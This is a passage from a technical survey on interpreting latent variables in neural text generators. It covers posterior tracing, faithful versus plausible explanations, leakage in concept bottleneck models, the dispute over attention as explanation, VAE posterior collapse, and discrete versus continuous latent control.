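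A low rate of unwanted changes means little by itself, because a system can achieve it by returning the text unchanged. When Hu and Li tested methods for reversing the sentiment of the Yelp reviews, an earlier method preserved the original wording best, scoring 80.1 against 42.3 for their own. But it often returned the review unchanged, and only 35.3% of its outputs had the requested sentiment, compared with 77.0% of theirs.

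## Tracing an output back to the choices behind it

Tracing starts from a finished text and looks for the choice behind it, the reverse of a what-if question. In an example from Wiseman and colleagues, a conventional encoder-decoder was given a table about the scientist Frederick Parker-Rhodes and described him as "an english mycology and plant pathology, mathematics at the university of uk". The phrase "university of uk" could be an invented fact about where he studied, or a botched attempt to express his country of residence, which the table gives as the UK. If the generator had a state for each field, a user could look up the state behind the phrase to find out which.

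### Four answers to "why this text?"

An interface could take the value it displays from any of four places:

- The record: the value of $z$ that the program drew and stored while writing.
- The exact posterior: $p(z|x,y)$, calculated from the generator's own probabilities with Bayes's rule.
- An approximate posterior: an estimate of $p(z|x,y)$ from an inference network trained together with the generator.
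- A separate verdict: the prediction of a model that someone trained independently to label finished texts.

| What the interface shows | Text the generator wrote | Text a user wrote or edited |
|---|---|---|
| record | yes, if the program drew and stored $z$ | no |
| exact posterior | yes, if the sum over $z$ is feasible | yes, on the same condition |
| approximate posterior | yes | yes, but less reliable on unusual text |
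| separate verdict | yes | yes, but less reliable on unusual text |

Only the record shows which value the program drew. In the restaurant example, the exact posterior probability of price given the sentence was 0.77, but the program may have drawn location. The record would then show location, and both the record and the posterior would be correct. If the program wrote this sentence many times, 77% of the records would show price.

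When a user typed the sentence, the generator made no choice. The posterior then indicates which choice the generator would probably have made if it had written the sentence.

Some machine-written text has no record of the choices behind it either. The summariser with the copy switch adds up each word's probabilities of being copied and generated before it picks one, so it never sets the switch. The posterior is still easy to calculate. In the earlier example, "water" had probability 0.42, of which 0.24 came from the article's second sentence, 0.16 from the tenth and 0.02 from the vocabulary. Dividing each by 0.42 gives posterior probabilities of 57%, 38% and 5% for the three routes once the program has written "water".

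### The best segmentation of a text

The neural template model can compute the exact posterior over whole sequences of states. The search that extracts templates from the training texts also finds the most probable segmentation of any other description, including one a person wrote.

The most probable explanation of an output can still be more likely wrong than right. In the two-state example, "cheap pub" had six possible explanations. Suppose their joint probabilities with the text are 0.016, 0.008, 0.006, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.002, which add up to 0.040. The best explanation then has a posterior probability of only 0.016 / 0.040 = 0.4. Individual labels can be more certain. If "pub" has the same state in the explanations with 0.016, 0.008 and one of those with 0.004, that label has a probability of 0.028 / 0.040 = 0.7. An interface that labels each phrase should therefore show each label's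 probability, which the same kind of recursion can compute, as well as the best segmentation.

### The gap in an approximate posterior

For the generator in posterior control, the exact calculation is out of reach, and Li and Rush use the inference network $q$ instead. Its error has a precise measure. Writing $\mathcal{L}(q)$ for the lower bound used in training,

$$\log p(y|x) = \mathcal{L}(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z|x,y)\big],$$

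where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[q\|p] = \sum_z q(z)\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$, is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the network gives price a probability of 0.95 for the restaurant sentence, where the true posterior is 0.77. The gap is

$$0.95 \log\frac{0.95}{0.774} + 0.05 \log\frac{0.05}{0.226} \approx 0.12.$$

Training for the bound alone pushes this gap towards zero. Posterior control also penalises the network for departing from the labels that string matching suggests, so $q$ is a compromise between the generator's posterior and what the designers expect the states to mean. (Li and Rush report a divergence of 12.8 for E2E, but it compares $q$ with the prior and does not measure this gap.)

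Importance sampling can also correct the estimate, using the generator's probabilities. Among 100 settings drawn from $q$, about 95 would be price and 5 location. The program weights each draw by $p(y,z|x)/q(z|x,y)$, which is 0.12 / 0.95 ≈ 0.126 for price and 0.035 / 0.05 = 0.7 for location. The weighted totals are 12 and 3.5, so price's share is again 0.77. Li and Rush use importance sampling to estimate how well their model predicts text, and an interface could apply it to traces. It works badly if $q$ almost never draws a setting that the generator makes likely.

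### A backward model that never sees the generator

The red underlines in CSI:Summarization come from a separately trained backward model. Its formula for $p(t_i|x,y)$ uses nothing from the summariser except the finished text, so it can be used to analyse any summary but can't be used to confirm how the summariser produced a sentence. If another summariser wrote the same sentence by copying from a different passage, the underlines would be identical.

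Suppose a backward model for restaurant descriptions displays a probability of 0.95 for price, while the generator's own posterior is 0.77. The backward model may be perfectly accurate on its training data, if 95% of the human descriptions with this wording are about price. It would still be wrong about this generator, and nothing in its training would penalise the error.

Gehrmann and colleagues write that the interface lets users "review the decisions" the model would have made to generate a given output. A separate model can't fully support that claim. The underlines work well for checking which parts of the article a summary covers, because that check compares two texts. But to stop an unwanted sentence from coming back, Anna needs to know which source sentence influenced the summariser, and the backward model can point her to the wrong one.

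### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be one without the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasoning the model never used.

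Their rules for testing faithfulness exclude human judgements of how good an explanation looks, because anyone able to judge its faithfulness would already have to understand the model. The rules also exclude improvements in users' work. Their example is an imagined system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help people make better decisions, although they have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

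By this standard, the evidence for the 2019 backward model is evidence of plausibility, because the team chose the version whose marks matched human intuition. This makes the marks easier to accept but does not show that they match what the summariser did.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it, and this applies to hooks too. But one assumption they find in the literature fits hooks badly, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that gives different explanations for models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. The two generators described earlier write identical texts with identical probabilities, but one uses a coin for style and the other uses a switch that combines style and topic. Their records differ, yet each correctly describes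 its own program. A latent variable's trace therefore has to match the mechanism as well as the outputs.

They consider perfect faithfulness unattainable and propose measuring the degree of faithfulness for particular models and tasks, or for particular kinds of input. For example, a trace might be reliable for restaurants with complete tables but poor for those with missing fields.

### Bypass

Even a correct record may fail to explain the text, because the prediction network can get the topic directly from the input instead of from $z$. If a table lists a price and little else, the network may write about price for either value of $z$. The record then correctly shows that the program drew price, but the draw did not affect the topic of the text.

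Researchers have studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, which classify an input in two steps. One network predicts named concepts, such as whiskers and a tail, and another predicts the label, such as "cat", from the concepts alone. The concept values can still carry extra information to the second network, which is known as leakage. The values are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and while 0.91 and 0.93 both mean "whiskers" to a reader, the second network can use the difference. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes leakage to training that requires each value to predict its concept but does not stop it from encoding other information. The paper proposes adding a penalty on information about the input that the concept does not account for.

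Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young", which helps it predict "male". The paper tests for leakage by training one classifier on the true values of the concepts least related to the label and another on the model's predicted values for those concepts. If the second classifier does better, the predicted values contain information besides their concepts.

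Discrete values leave less room for leakage, but an experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) suggests that they don't eliminate it. The experiment used random, meaningless concepts, and as their number grew, even values rounded to 0 or 1 predicted the label better. Graded values always did better still. This result counts against the claim in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) that rounding prevents leakage completely, which that paper makes alongside the claim that leakage comes only from graded values.

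A single switch between price and location can carry at most one bit. But a sequence of GenNI's states, with about twenty possible values for each word, can carry up to 65 bits over fifteen words, so the states could encode a lot of information that isn't in their names.

Information can also bypass the concepts. Because a list of concepts is rarely complete, many designers add a side channel, an unlabelled path from the input to the prediction. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, point out that a model may then ignore its concepts. It may need the side channel even when the concepts fully determine the answer. For example, if the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, a predictor that only adds up weighted concepts cannot compute it and has to get the answer from the side channel.

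Their Sidechannel Independence Score runs the model normally and then with the side channel replaced by values unrelated to the input. The score is the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same. (With 1,000 test inputs, their formula gives a margin of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, not the 2 in their worked example.)

A text generator has a side channel by design, since it needs $x$ for the restaurant's name and the earlier words for grammar, so requiring complete independence would make no sense. A suitable version of the test would keep $z$ fixed, swap in other restaurants' tables, and count how often the topic still matches $z$.

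*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) goes further and argues that some leakage is necessary for accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. On this view, interventions can still work if they preserve the leaked information and if the information about each concept stays separate. For hooks, this suggests that names and grammar may reach the output by any path, but the trace fails if the topic bypasses the hook.

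Earlier words often carry the topic, so if a user switches from price to location halfway through a description, the words already written still make the model more likely to write about price. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) addresses the corresponding problem in classifiers, where the side channel often stays unchanged after a user sets a concept. Its model learns how the concepts and the side channel are correlated and adjusts the side channel to suit the new setting. The result is closer to conditioning on the concept than to a pure intervention, so the change may also bring in correlations from the training data.

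*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs that makes the bypass visible. Its concept module makes each word's score an exact sum of contributions, so users can see how much came from concepts and how much from the bypass. The developers report, from their own measurements, that the concepts' share grows with scale. The exact sum doesn't guarantee that the concepts are named correctly.

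### Testing a trace

The most direct test for bypass is to change $z$ and score the same text again. The restaurant sentence has probability 0.4 under price and 0.05 under location, a ratio of eight, so the setting clearly mattered. A ratio of one would mean the setting had no effect. This test requires no new samples and works on a single text.

Splitting the ratio up by word in an interface can mislead users. Suppose the sentence begins with "Cheap", and each later word has the same probability under both settings, given the words before it. The entire factor of eight is then assigned to the first word, although the later words also depend on $z$ through "Cheap". For a choice that governs the whole sentence, the total ratio is the relevant one.

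A broader test estimates how much information $z$ carries about the text when the input is known:

$$I(Z;Y|x) = \sum_{z} p(z|x) \sum_{y} p(y|x,z)\, \log_2 \frac{p(y|x,z)}{p(y|x)}$$

For a choice with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, the mutual information between $z$ and the text can't exceed 0.88 bits, the uncertainty of the choice. It is zero if the text is independent of $z$. It is also zero if the hook network always picks location for a given table, even if setting the hook to price would change every word. A low value therefore doesn't prove that the hook is useless.

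Li and Rush report perplexity, which is loosely the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. On E2E, it is 3.70 for the full model but 2.35 when the generator receives the states inferred from the finished text. The difference is roughly 0.65 bits per word, and they conclude that the generator uses its states. Without the constraints that tie states to meanings, the figures are 3.74 and 1.81, a difference of roughly 1.05 bits. The unconstrained states thus carried more information about the words, so this test measures how much the generator uses its states, not how easily people can interpret them.

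Neither test checks whether the interface displays the right value. To check this, evaluators can generate 1,000 descriptions, store each $z$, hide the records and then compare them with the trace. A trace that always showed location would be right about 70% of the time, so the result has to beat that. The displayed probabilities should also be accurate, so that about 95% of the cases marked 0.95 match the record. The backward model in the example would be right only 77% of the time on that sentence. Gehrmann and colleagues report no comparison of this kind. Such a comparison would cover only generated text, and its results would apply less to a user's sentences the more they differ from the generator's.

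### The dispute over attention

The grey ribbons in CSI:Summarization show attention weights. Whether such weights explain anything has been in dispute since Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied text classifiers and argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should lead to a different prediction. For a negative film review, they constructed very different weights that left the prediction unchanged. Randomly shuffling the weights also often had little effect, probably because each word's vector already contains information about its neighbours, so the network can get similar information from many positions.

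Serrano and Smith tested attention by erasing words. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that they often had to remove many words to change a decision, although the words with the highest weights generally had more influence than those with the lowest.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention explains a prediction depends on how one defines explanation, and that a fair test must include the rest of the model. Shuffling the weights of a finished network doesn't show that training could have produced the shuffled weights. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with uniform weights. If uniform weights work equally well, the task doesn't need attention, so it can't show whether attention explains anything. They also trained networks to imitate a model's predictions using different attention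 weights, but those weights did badly in a separate diagnostic test. The original weights therefore contained useful information, even if they were not the only possible explanation.

People can prefer attention weights that are a poor guide to which words influenced the output. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), raters preferred trained attention weights to untrained ones in 34.7% of about 700 comparisons, and the untrained ones in 18.0%. Yet finding the most influential word by following the trained weights took 17 attempts on average, more than the random baseline. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), theoretical work had not settled whether attention weights explain a model's output.

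Much of this evidence comes from classifiers with a single attention layer, and copy attention in a summariser works differently. Its weights are probabilities of copying particular words, so moving weight from "water" to "ice" changes what the program is likely to write. Gehrmann and colleagues therefore call copy attention directly interpretable, because a high value means that the model is copying that word. This is true only if the copy switch also gives copying a high probability. If that probability is 0.1, even a weight of 0.9 contributes only 0.09 to the probability of writing the word. Ribbons that multiplied the two would accurately show where a copied word came from, but not why the summariser attended to that passage.

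### From "z is in the model" to "z explains the output"

The argument for reading a hook as an explanation has five steps, and each can fail.

1. *The program chose a value of $z$ before writing.* Programs that sum over $z$ never choose one. Designers can instead have the program draw $z$ first and then write, which leaves the probabilities of all texts unchanged. For sentences that users write, no such repair exists, and the interface should label the displayed value as an inference.

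2. *The interface shows the value that the program chose.* A backward model may show another one. The interface can avoid this by displaying the record, or, where it has none, an estimate that evaluators have checked against records of generated text.

3. *The value made a difference to this text.* The network may have taken the same information from the table or the earlier words. Rescoring the text usually reveals this, but it can also mislead. If $z$ and the earlier words were each enough to keep the description on price, changing $z$ alone has no effect, and the test wrongly suggests that $z$ was irrelevant. Evaluators then need to change the earlier words as well.

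4. *The name of the value describes what it did.* State 50 in the neural template model usually writes the cuisine, but it wrote "riverside" for a restaurant with no cuisine in its table. Defenders of hooks can reply that a name need not be right every time, provided that the interface shows how often it is right for similar inputs.

5. *A choice that passes these tests explains the text.* A sceptic will say that this only moves the mystery back a step, because the hook network that preferred price is itself a large network full of unreadable vectors. The best reply is to limit the claim. The choice explains why the description is about price and not about location, which may be all that an editor needs to know before changing the setting. Someone who wants to know why the program preferred price has to examine the hook network, and the value of $z$ is no help with that.

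## Discrete and continuous latent variables compared

Restaurant topics, control states and copy tags each take one of a finite set of values. Many other text generators use a latent vector of real numbers. Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi (2018), in *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation*, preferred discrete variables because they are easier to interpret and correspond naturally to categories such as topics. A generator can learn to produce text without using its latent variable, whether discrete or continuous, and interpreting the variable is useful only if it affects the text. Testing the claim therefore requires some knowledge of how each kind is trained.

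### Training a continuous variable

The standard model with a continuous latent variable is the variational autoencoder. Its encoder maps a text $y$ to a distribution $q(z|y)$ over vectors $z$, and its decoder learns to reconstruct $y$ from a vector drawn from that distribution. After training, the decoder can generate new texts from vectors drawn from a fixed prior $p(z)$.

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) show why representing each text as a distribution works better than representing it as a single vector. They trained an ordinary autoencoder, which gives each sentence one point, and decoded points on the line between "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal". One result was "horses are to buy any groceries". The decoder had only learned to handle the points that belong to real sentences. In a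 variational autoencoder, each sentence covers a region, so training also covers the space around each point.

Training maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the text:

$$\log p(y) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(y|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z|y)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

This is the bound that Li and Rush used for posterior control, rearranged and without an input $x$. The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the text well. The second term penalizes departures from the prior. Without this penalty, the encoder would shrink each region to almost nothing and the model would become an ordinary autoencoder.

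For a single number $z$ with mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and a standard bell-curve prior, the charge is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big).$$

For a text with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the KL divergence from the prior is 0.82 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a text with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the divergence is zero, but the distribution then matches the prior and gives the decoder no information about the text.

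The program can train the encoder despite the random draw because it can write the draw as $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution. With $\varepsilon = -0.4$, the example gives $z = 0.8$. If training raises $\mu$ by 0.1, $z$ also rises by 0.1, so the program can calculate how a small change in the encoder affects the output.

### Training a discrete variable

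A discrete choice does not change smoothly with its probabilities. If training raises the probability of the price topic from 0.30 to 0.31, the sampled topic almost always stays the same.

When there are few values, the program can avoid drawing altogether and sum over all of them. The gradient, which is the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, is then exact:

$$\nabla \log p(y|x) = \sum_z p(z|x,y)\; \nabla \log p(y,z|x)$$

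Each value's update is weighted by that value's posterior probability. For the restaurant sentence, the update for price gets 77% of the weight and the update for location gets 23%. The recursion in the neural template model extends this method to sequences of states. The method is infeasible for Zhao and colleagues' largest model, which has 20 independent variables with ten values each, or $10^{20}$ combinations.

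The score-function method tries only one value at a time. It draws $z$, measures the result $f(z)$, and adjusts the parameters to make that draw more likely in proportion to the result:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\big[f(z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\big[f(z)\, \nabla \log p(z)\big]$$

Suppose a parameter $a$ sets the probability of price to $1/(1+e^{-a})$, currently 0.3, and $f(z)$ is the probability of the restaurant sentence, 0.4 under price and 0.05 under location. The true gradient is 0.0735. Drawing price gives an estimate of $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$, and drawing location gives $0.05 \times (-0.3) = -0.015$. Over many draws the estimates average to the true gradient, but 70% of them have the wrong sign. If the program first subtracts the average of $f(z)$, 0.155, the two estimates become about 0.17 and 0.03, which vary much less and still average to 0.0735. Even with such corrections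 the estimates can be noisy. In *Paraphrase Generation with Latent Bag of Words*, Fu, Feng and Cunningham (2020) decided against the method because of its high variance in practice.

Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the choice with a blend. It starts from the same totals as the Gumbel-max method, each a log probability plus a random draw $g_i$, but turns them into weights instead of picking the highest:

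$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of value $i$, and lowering the temperature $\tau$ brings the weights closer to a single choice. For example, if three values have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 and the draws are 0.2, −0.3 and 1.1, the weights at $\tau = 1$ are 0.32, 0.04 and 0.64. At $\tau = 0.1$, the third weight rises to 0.999. The weights change smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can pass through them. But at high temperatures the decoder is trained on blends of values that no user can select, and at very low temperatures the gradients become erratic.

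Vector quantisation starts from a continuous vector. The model keeps a codebook, a learned table with one vector for each value of $z$, and replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry. Suppose the encoder produces (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distances are

$$(0.9-1)^2 + (0.2-0)^2 = 0.05 \quad\text{and}\quad (0.9-0)^2 + (0.2-1)^2 = 1.45,$$

so the decoder receives (1, 0).

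A small change to the encoder usually leaves the nearest code the same, so the true gradient is zero. The straight-through method instead calculates the gradient as if the encoder's vector had not been replaced by the code. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the code (1, 0) and uses it as the gradient for the encoder's vector (0.9, 0.2). This is not a correct gradient, but it often points in a useful direction.

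The codes have to move as well. T5VQVAE, a quantised autoencoder presented by Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, adds two terms to the training loss. Writing $e$ for the encoder's vector and $c$ for the selected code, they are

$$\|\mathrm{sg}[e] - c\|^2 + 0.25\,\|e - \mathrm{sg}[c]\|^2,$$

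where $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a quantity that the update treats as fixed. The first term pulls the code towards the vector, and the second pulls the vector more gently towards the code. One update with a step size of 0.1 moves the code from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0.04) and the vector from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.905, 0.19). Zhang and colleagues found it more stable to update the codes with a moving average. They also tried Gumbel-softmax, but had trouble getting it to converge.

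### Why a strong decoder ignores the variable

Bowman and colleagues found that a straightforward variational autoencoder for sentences almost always suffers posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every sentence the same distribution, the prior. The KL divergence term in the training objective then falls to zero, and the decoder works like an ordinary language model.

The reason is that a decoder that writes word by word can represent any distribution over texts without help from $z$. A latent variable improves the bound only if it saves the decoder more than it costs, and on a standard test it didn't. The text came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences. An ordinary language model had an average loss of 100 nats on the test set. With all their remedies in place, Bowman and colleagues got the loss for reconstructing the words down to 99, but $z$ itself cost 2,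 for a total of 101. (The total is an upper limit on the true loss, so the model may be slightly better than it looks.)

Early training also makes the problem worse. The encoder's first vectors are noisy and uninformative, while the decoder can quickly learn which words tend to follow one another. The decoder therefore learns to ignore $z$. Hardly any gradient then reaches the encoder, and nothing pushes the model to start using $z$. Earlier image models avoided this by accident, because their decoders generated each pixel independently and needed $z$ to get good results.

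Bowman and colleagues used two remedies to keep the decoder from ignoring $z$. One sets the weight of the KL penalty to zero at first and gradually raises it to one, so that the encoder can store information in $z$ before being penalized for it. The other, word dropout, hides some of the earlier words from the decoder during training. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes that gradually raising the weight normally has to be combined with word dropout or early stopping, because otherwise the decoder still stops using $z$ once the full penalty applies. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) trained an autoencoder without the gradual increase, and different draws of $z$ produced almost the same sentence.

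Word dropout taken to its limit hides all the earlier words from the decoder. In this setting, the loss was 135 without a latent variable and 125 with one, of which 15 came from the loss term for $z$. The decoder now relied heavily on $z$, but it was a far worse model of English than the one with a loss of 100. Weakening the decoder to make it use a latent variable can therefore reduce the quality of the text. Large pretrained language models are much stronger decoders, so adding a latent strategy variable to one of them carries the same risk.

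### What discreteness cures

Zhao and colleagues tried the obvious alternative, a variational autoencoder with discrete variables, and under standard training it also collapsed. The codes had zero mutual information with the sentences. Their explanation applies to any kind of latent variable. Averaged over all texts, the charge splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_y\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z|y)\,\|\,p(z)\big] = I(Z;Y) + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

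Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of $z$ over the whole collection. The first part is the information that $z$ carries about the text, so the standard bound directly penalises what makes $z$ useful. Zhao and colleagues kept only the second part and estimated it from small batches of sentences.

Suppose a batch contains four sentences and a two-valued variable has equal prior probabilities. The encoder confidently assigns two sentences to each value. The standard penalty is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for every sentence, because each has a definite value. The revised penalty is zero, because both values are equally common across the batch.

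They tested this on Penn Treebank sentences by measuring the decoder's perplexity when it reconstructs a sentence from its latent values. An ordinary language model, which is given no latent values, scored 116.22.

| Latent variable | Training | Reconstruction perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| continuous | standard bound with remedies for collapse | 73.49 |
| discrete | standard bound with remedies for collapse | 70.84 |
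| discrete | revised charge | 52.53 |

Changing the objective made a large difference, whereas switching from continuous to discrete latent variables made little. The continuous result comes from an earlier paper, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable. The measure also favours models that send more information through $z$, because it includes no penalty for that information.

Vector quantisation avoids the effect of the KL penalty in another way. The encoder always selects exactly one of the $K$ codes, so if the prior gives all codes the same probability, the penalty is $\log K$ for every text. A constant does not affect training, and Zhang and colleagues leave it out. They present this as an advantage over Gaussian autoencoders, but a continuous variable can have it too. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* describes models whose encoder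 gives every text the same fixed amount of uncertainty, which also makes the penalty constant, though collapse returns if the encoder is allowed to learn the uncertainty.

### Unused codes

A constant KL term removes the incentive to ignore $z$, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses its codebook. If the encoder assigned every text to the same one of 512 codes, the KL term would still be $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits. In Zhao and colleagues' equation, the mismatch with the prior would account for all 9 bits, and $z$ would carry no information about the text. If the encoder used eight codes equally often, $z$ would carry 3 bits and the mismatch would be 6 bits.

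Codes can go unused because each update moves only the selected code. In the example above, the update moved the code (1, 0) but left (0, 1) where it was. If the encoder's vectors all stay closer to the first code, the second is never selected and so never moves. A common fix is to move unused codes to places where the encoder has recently produced vectors.

A user who picks an unused code in an interface gives the decoder a vector that it never received in training, so the fourth condition (that a setting should not damage the text) is likely to fail.

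Zhao and colleagues' revised penalty counteracts the problem because it is lowest when the model uses all values equally. But texts don't fall into equal groups, and Zhao and colleagues point out that equal use forces the model to split a frequent kind of sentence among several codes. A user who wants the system to make a request may then find four codes for requests with no obvious difference between them.

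### How much information a choice can carry

A codebook of 512 entries can convey at most 9 bits per position, so a sequence of ten codes can convey at most 90. A vector of real numbers has no such limit in theory, since a single number with enough decimal places could encode a whole book. In a variational autoencoder, however, sampling noise limits how much the vector can convey. For example, if one of its numbers has a standard deviation of 1 across all texts and 0.5 for any one text, and both distributions are normal, that number carries 1 bit.

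In practice, a continuous vector can carry little information. The average KL term is an upper limit on the information in $z$, and in Bowman and colleagues' standard model it was 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, which is less than a single choice among eight values. T5VQVAE selects one of 10,000 codebook entries for every token, which allows 13.3 bits per token. An ordinary language model with a perplexity of 116 needs only about 6.9 bits to identify a word, so the sequence of codes could easily encode the whole sentence, which helps reconstruction but makes the codes harder to interpret.

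### Changing one thing at a time

A good control changes one property without changing the others. Mercatali and Freitas (2021), in *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, argue that discrete variables suit this purpose because most properties of a sentence have few values, such as the three grammatical tenses in their data. They tested this on 37,000 simple sentences labelled with nine properties, including tense, negation and the number of the subject. For each model, they varied one latent variable, kept the others fixed and read the results. A property counted as separated if it changed and nothing else did.

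The discrete model changed only the tense of "you will not attend the party", producing "you did not attend the party" and "you do not attend the party". A continuous model given the same task kept the tense and changed the verb and object, producing "you will not sign the paper".

| Model | Latent variables | Designed to separate properties | Properties separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | continuous | yes | 7 of 9 |
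| βTC-VAE | continuous | yes | 6 of 9 |
| VQ-VAE | discrete | no | 2 of 9 |
| JointVAE | discrete and continuous | yes | 4 of 9 |
| Mercatali and Freitas | discrete | yes | 8 of 9 |

The plain quantised model did worst, so discreteness alone doesn't separate properties, as Mercatali and Freitas say. Their own model and FactorVAE both penalise statistical dependence between the latent variables. These two models make the closest comparison of discrete with continuous, and they differ by one property.

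Even that comparison changes both the type of variable and the information given to the model. The experimenters told the discrete model how many values each property has, such as three for tense and two for negation. The continuous models could not receive this information because a continuous variable does not have a fixed number of values. Being able to use it is a real advantage of discrete variables when designers know the categories in advance, but it would not help with a property whose categories nobody has listed.

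On 600,000 Yelp reviews, they measured how exclusively each property belongs to one latent variable by taking the difference in mutual information with that property between the best variable and the second best. The discrete model scored 0.49, and the best purely continuous model scored 0.30. On two other measures, the gap was small or reversed. When they used the latent variables to switch a property in existing sentences, the discrete model had the highest accuracy in seven of ten tests. On the reviews, it was least accurate at switching tense, succeeding 65% of the time.

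Zhang and colleagues compared T5VQVAE with Optimus, a large Gaussian autoencoder that represents a whole sentence as one vector. The texts were short scientific explanations, such as "an animal requires warmth in cold environments", and mathematical formulas. One task was to reproduce a text, and another was to generate the conclusion that follows from two statements or the result of applying an operation to a formula. The table shows their BLEU scores, converted to the 100-point scale, and uses the best Optimus setting for each measure.

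| Measure | Optimus | T5VQVAE small | T5VQVAE base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing explanations, BLEU | 68 | 81 | 82 |
| Reproducing explanations, perplexity (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.58 | 2.11 |
| Drawing conclusions, BLEU | 8 | 11 | 46 |
| Deriving formulas similar to the training set, BLEU | 79 | 75 | 76 |
| Deriving longer formulas, BLEU | 44 | 50 | 50 |
| Smoothness between two sentences | 0.22 | not reported | 0.65 |

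The quantised model usually does better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantisation because the models differ in other ways. Optimus combines pretrained BERT and GPT-2, while T5VQVAE uses pretrained T5. Optimus also encodes each sentence as a single vector, while T5VQVAE has a code for every token. The underlying model clearly matters, since the small and base versions of T5VQVAE use the same quantisation but score 11 and 46 on the conclusions task. An ordinary base-size T5 without a latent bottleneck scored 57.

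The smoothness score measures how direct the path is from one sentence to another. It divides the distance between the two sentences by the total distance travelled, so a direct path scores 1 and a path about 1.5 times as long scores 0.65. Between a sentence about birds with "a speckled brown color" and one about mammals without wings, T5VQVAE's path passed through "speckled brown feathers" and "speckled wings". Optimus took a less direct path, at one point going from "some species mammals have wings" to "most birds don't have wings".

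The discrete model, T5VQVAE, did better than the continuous model, Optimus, on the test of smoothness. T5VQVAE has a code for each token and can change one word at a time, whereas a small step in Optimus's sentence vector can change any word. Zhang and colleagues also computed the two models' paths differently. For Optimus they followed a straight line, and for T5VQVAE they chose each new code by its distance from both the previous code and the target.

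Local control also had limits. When Zhang and colleagues varied the code for "object" while the model was drawing a conclusion about children, the output changed from "a child is a kind of object" to sentences such as "a boy is a kind of young object". They concluded that the reasoning had already taken place in the encoder, so changing a code afterwards did not produce a sensible variation of the argument.

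Zhang, the first author of the T5VQVAE paper, examines both continuous spaces and quantisation in the doctoral thesis *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026). The chapter on quantisation evaluates T5VQVAE with the same measures as the paper, so it is not an independent test. The thesis also reports that a continuous space gives more localised control when a small additional network learns from labelled clusters of meanings. This agrees with the results on grounding in data-to-text systems, where knowledge about the task improved control more than the type of model did.

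None of these studies isolated the effect of discreteness. To do so, researchers would have to train two models with the same decoder, number of latent positions and information limit, and have only one of them replace its vectors with the nearest codes.

### Steering with gradients

Continuous variables have one clear technical advantage, which is that a program can calculate which small change to $z$ would bring the text closer to a goal. Diffusion-LM, presented in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022), is designed to use this. The model starts with a random vector for each word position and removes noise from all of them together over hundreds of steps, until every vector is close to that of an actual word. The intermediate vectors are its latent variables.

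To steer the text, the program uses a classifier that estimates from the noisy vectors whether the finished text will meet a requirement $c$, such as mentioning Japanese food. At each step it nudges the vectors $u$ in the direction that increases

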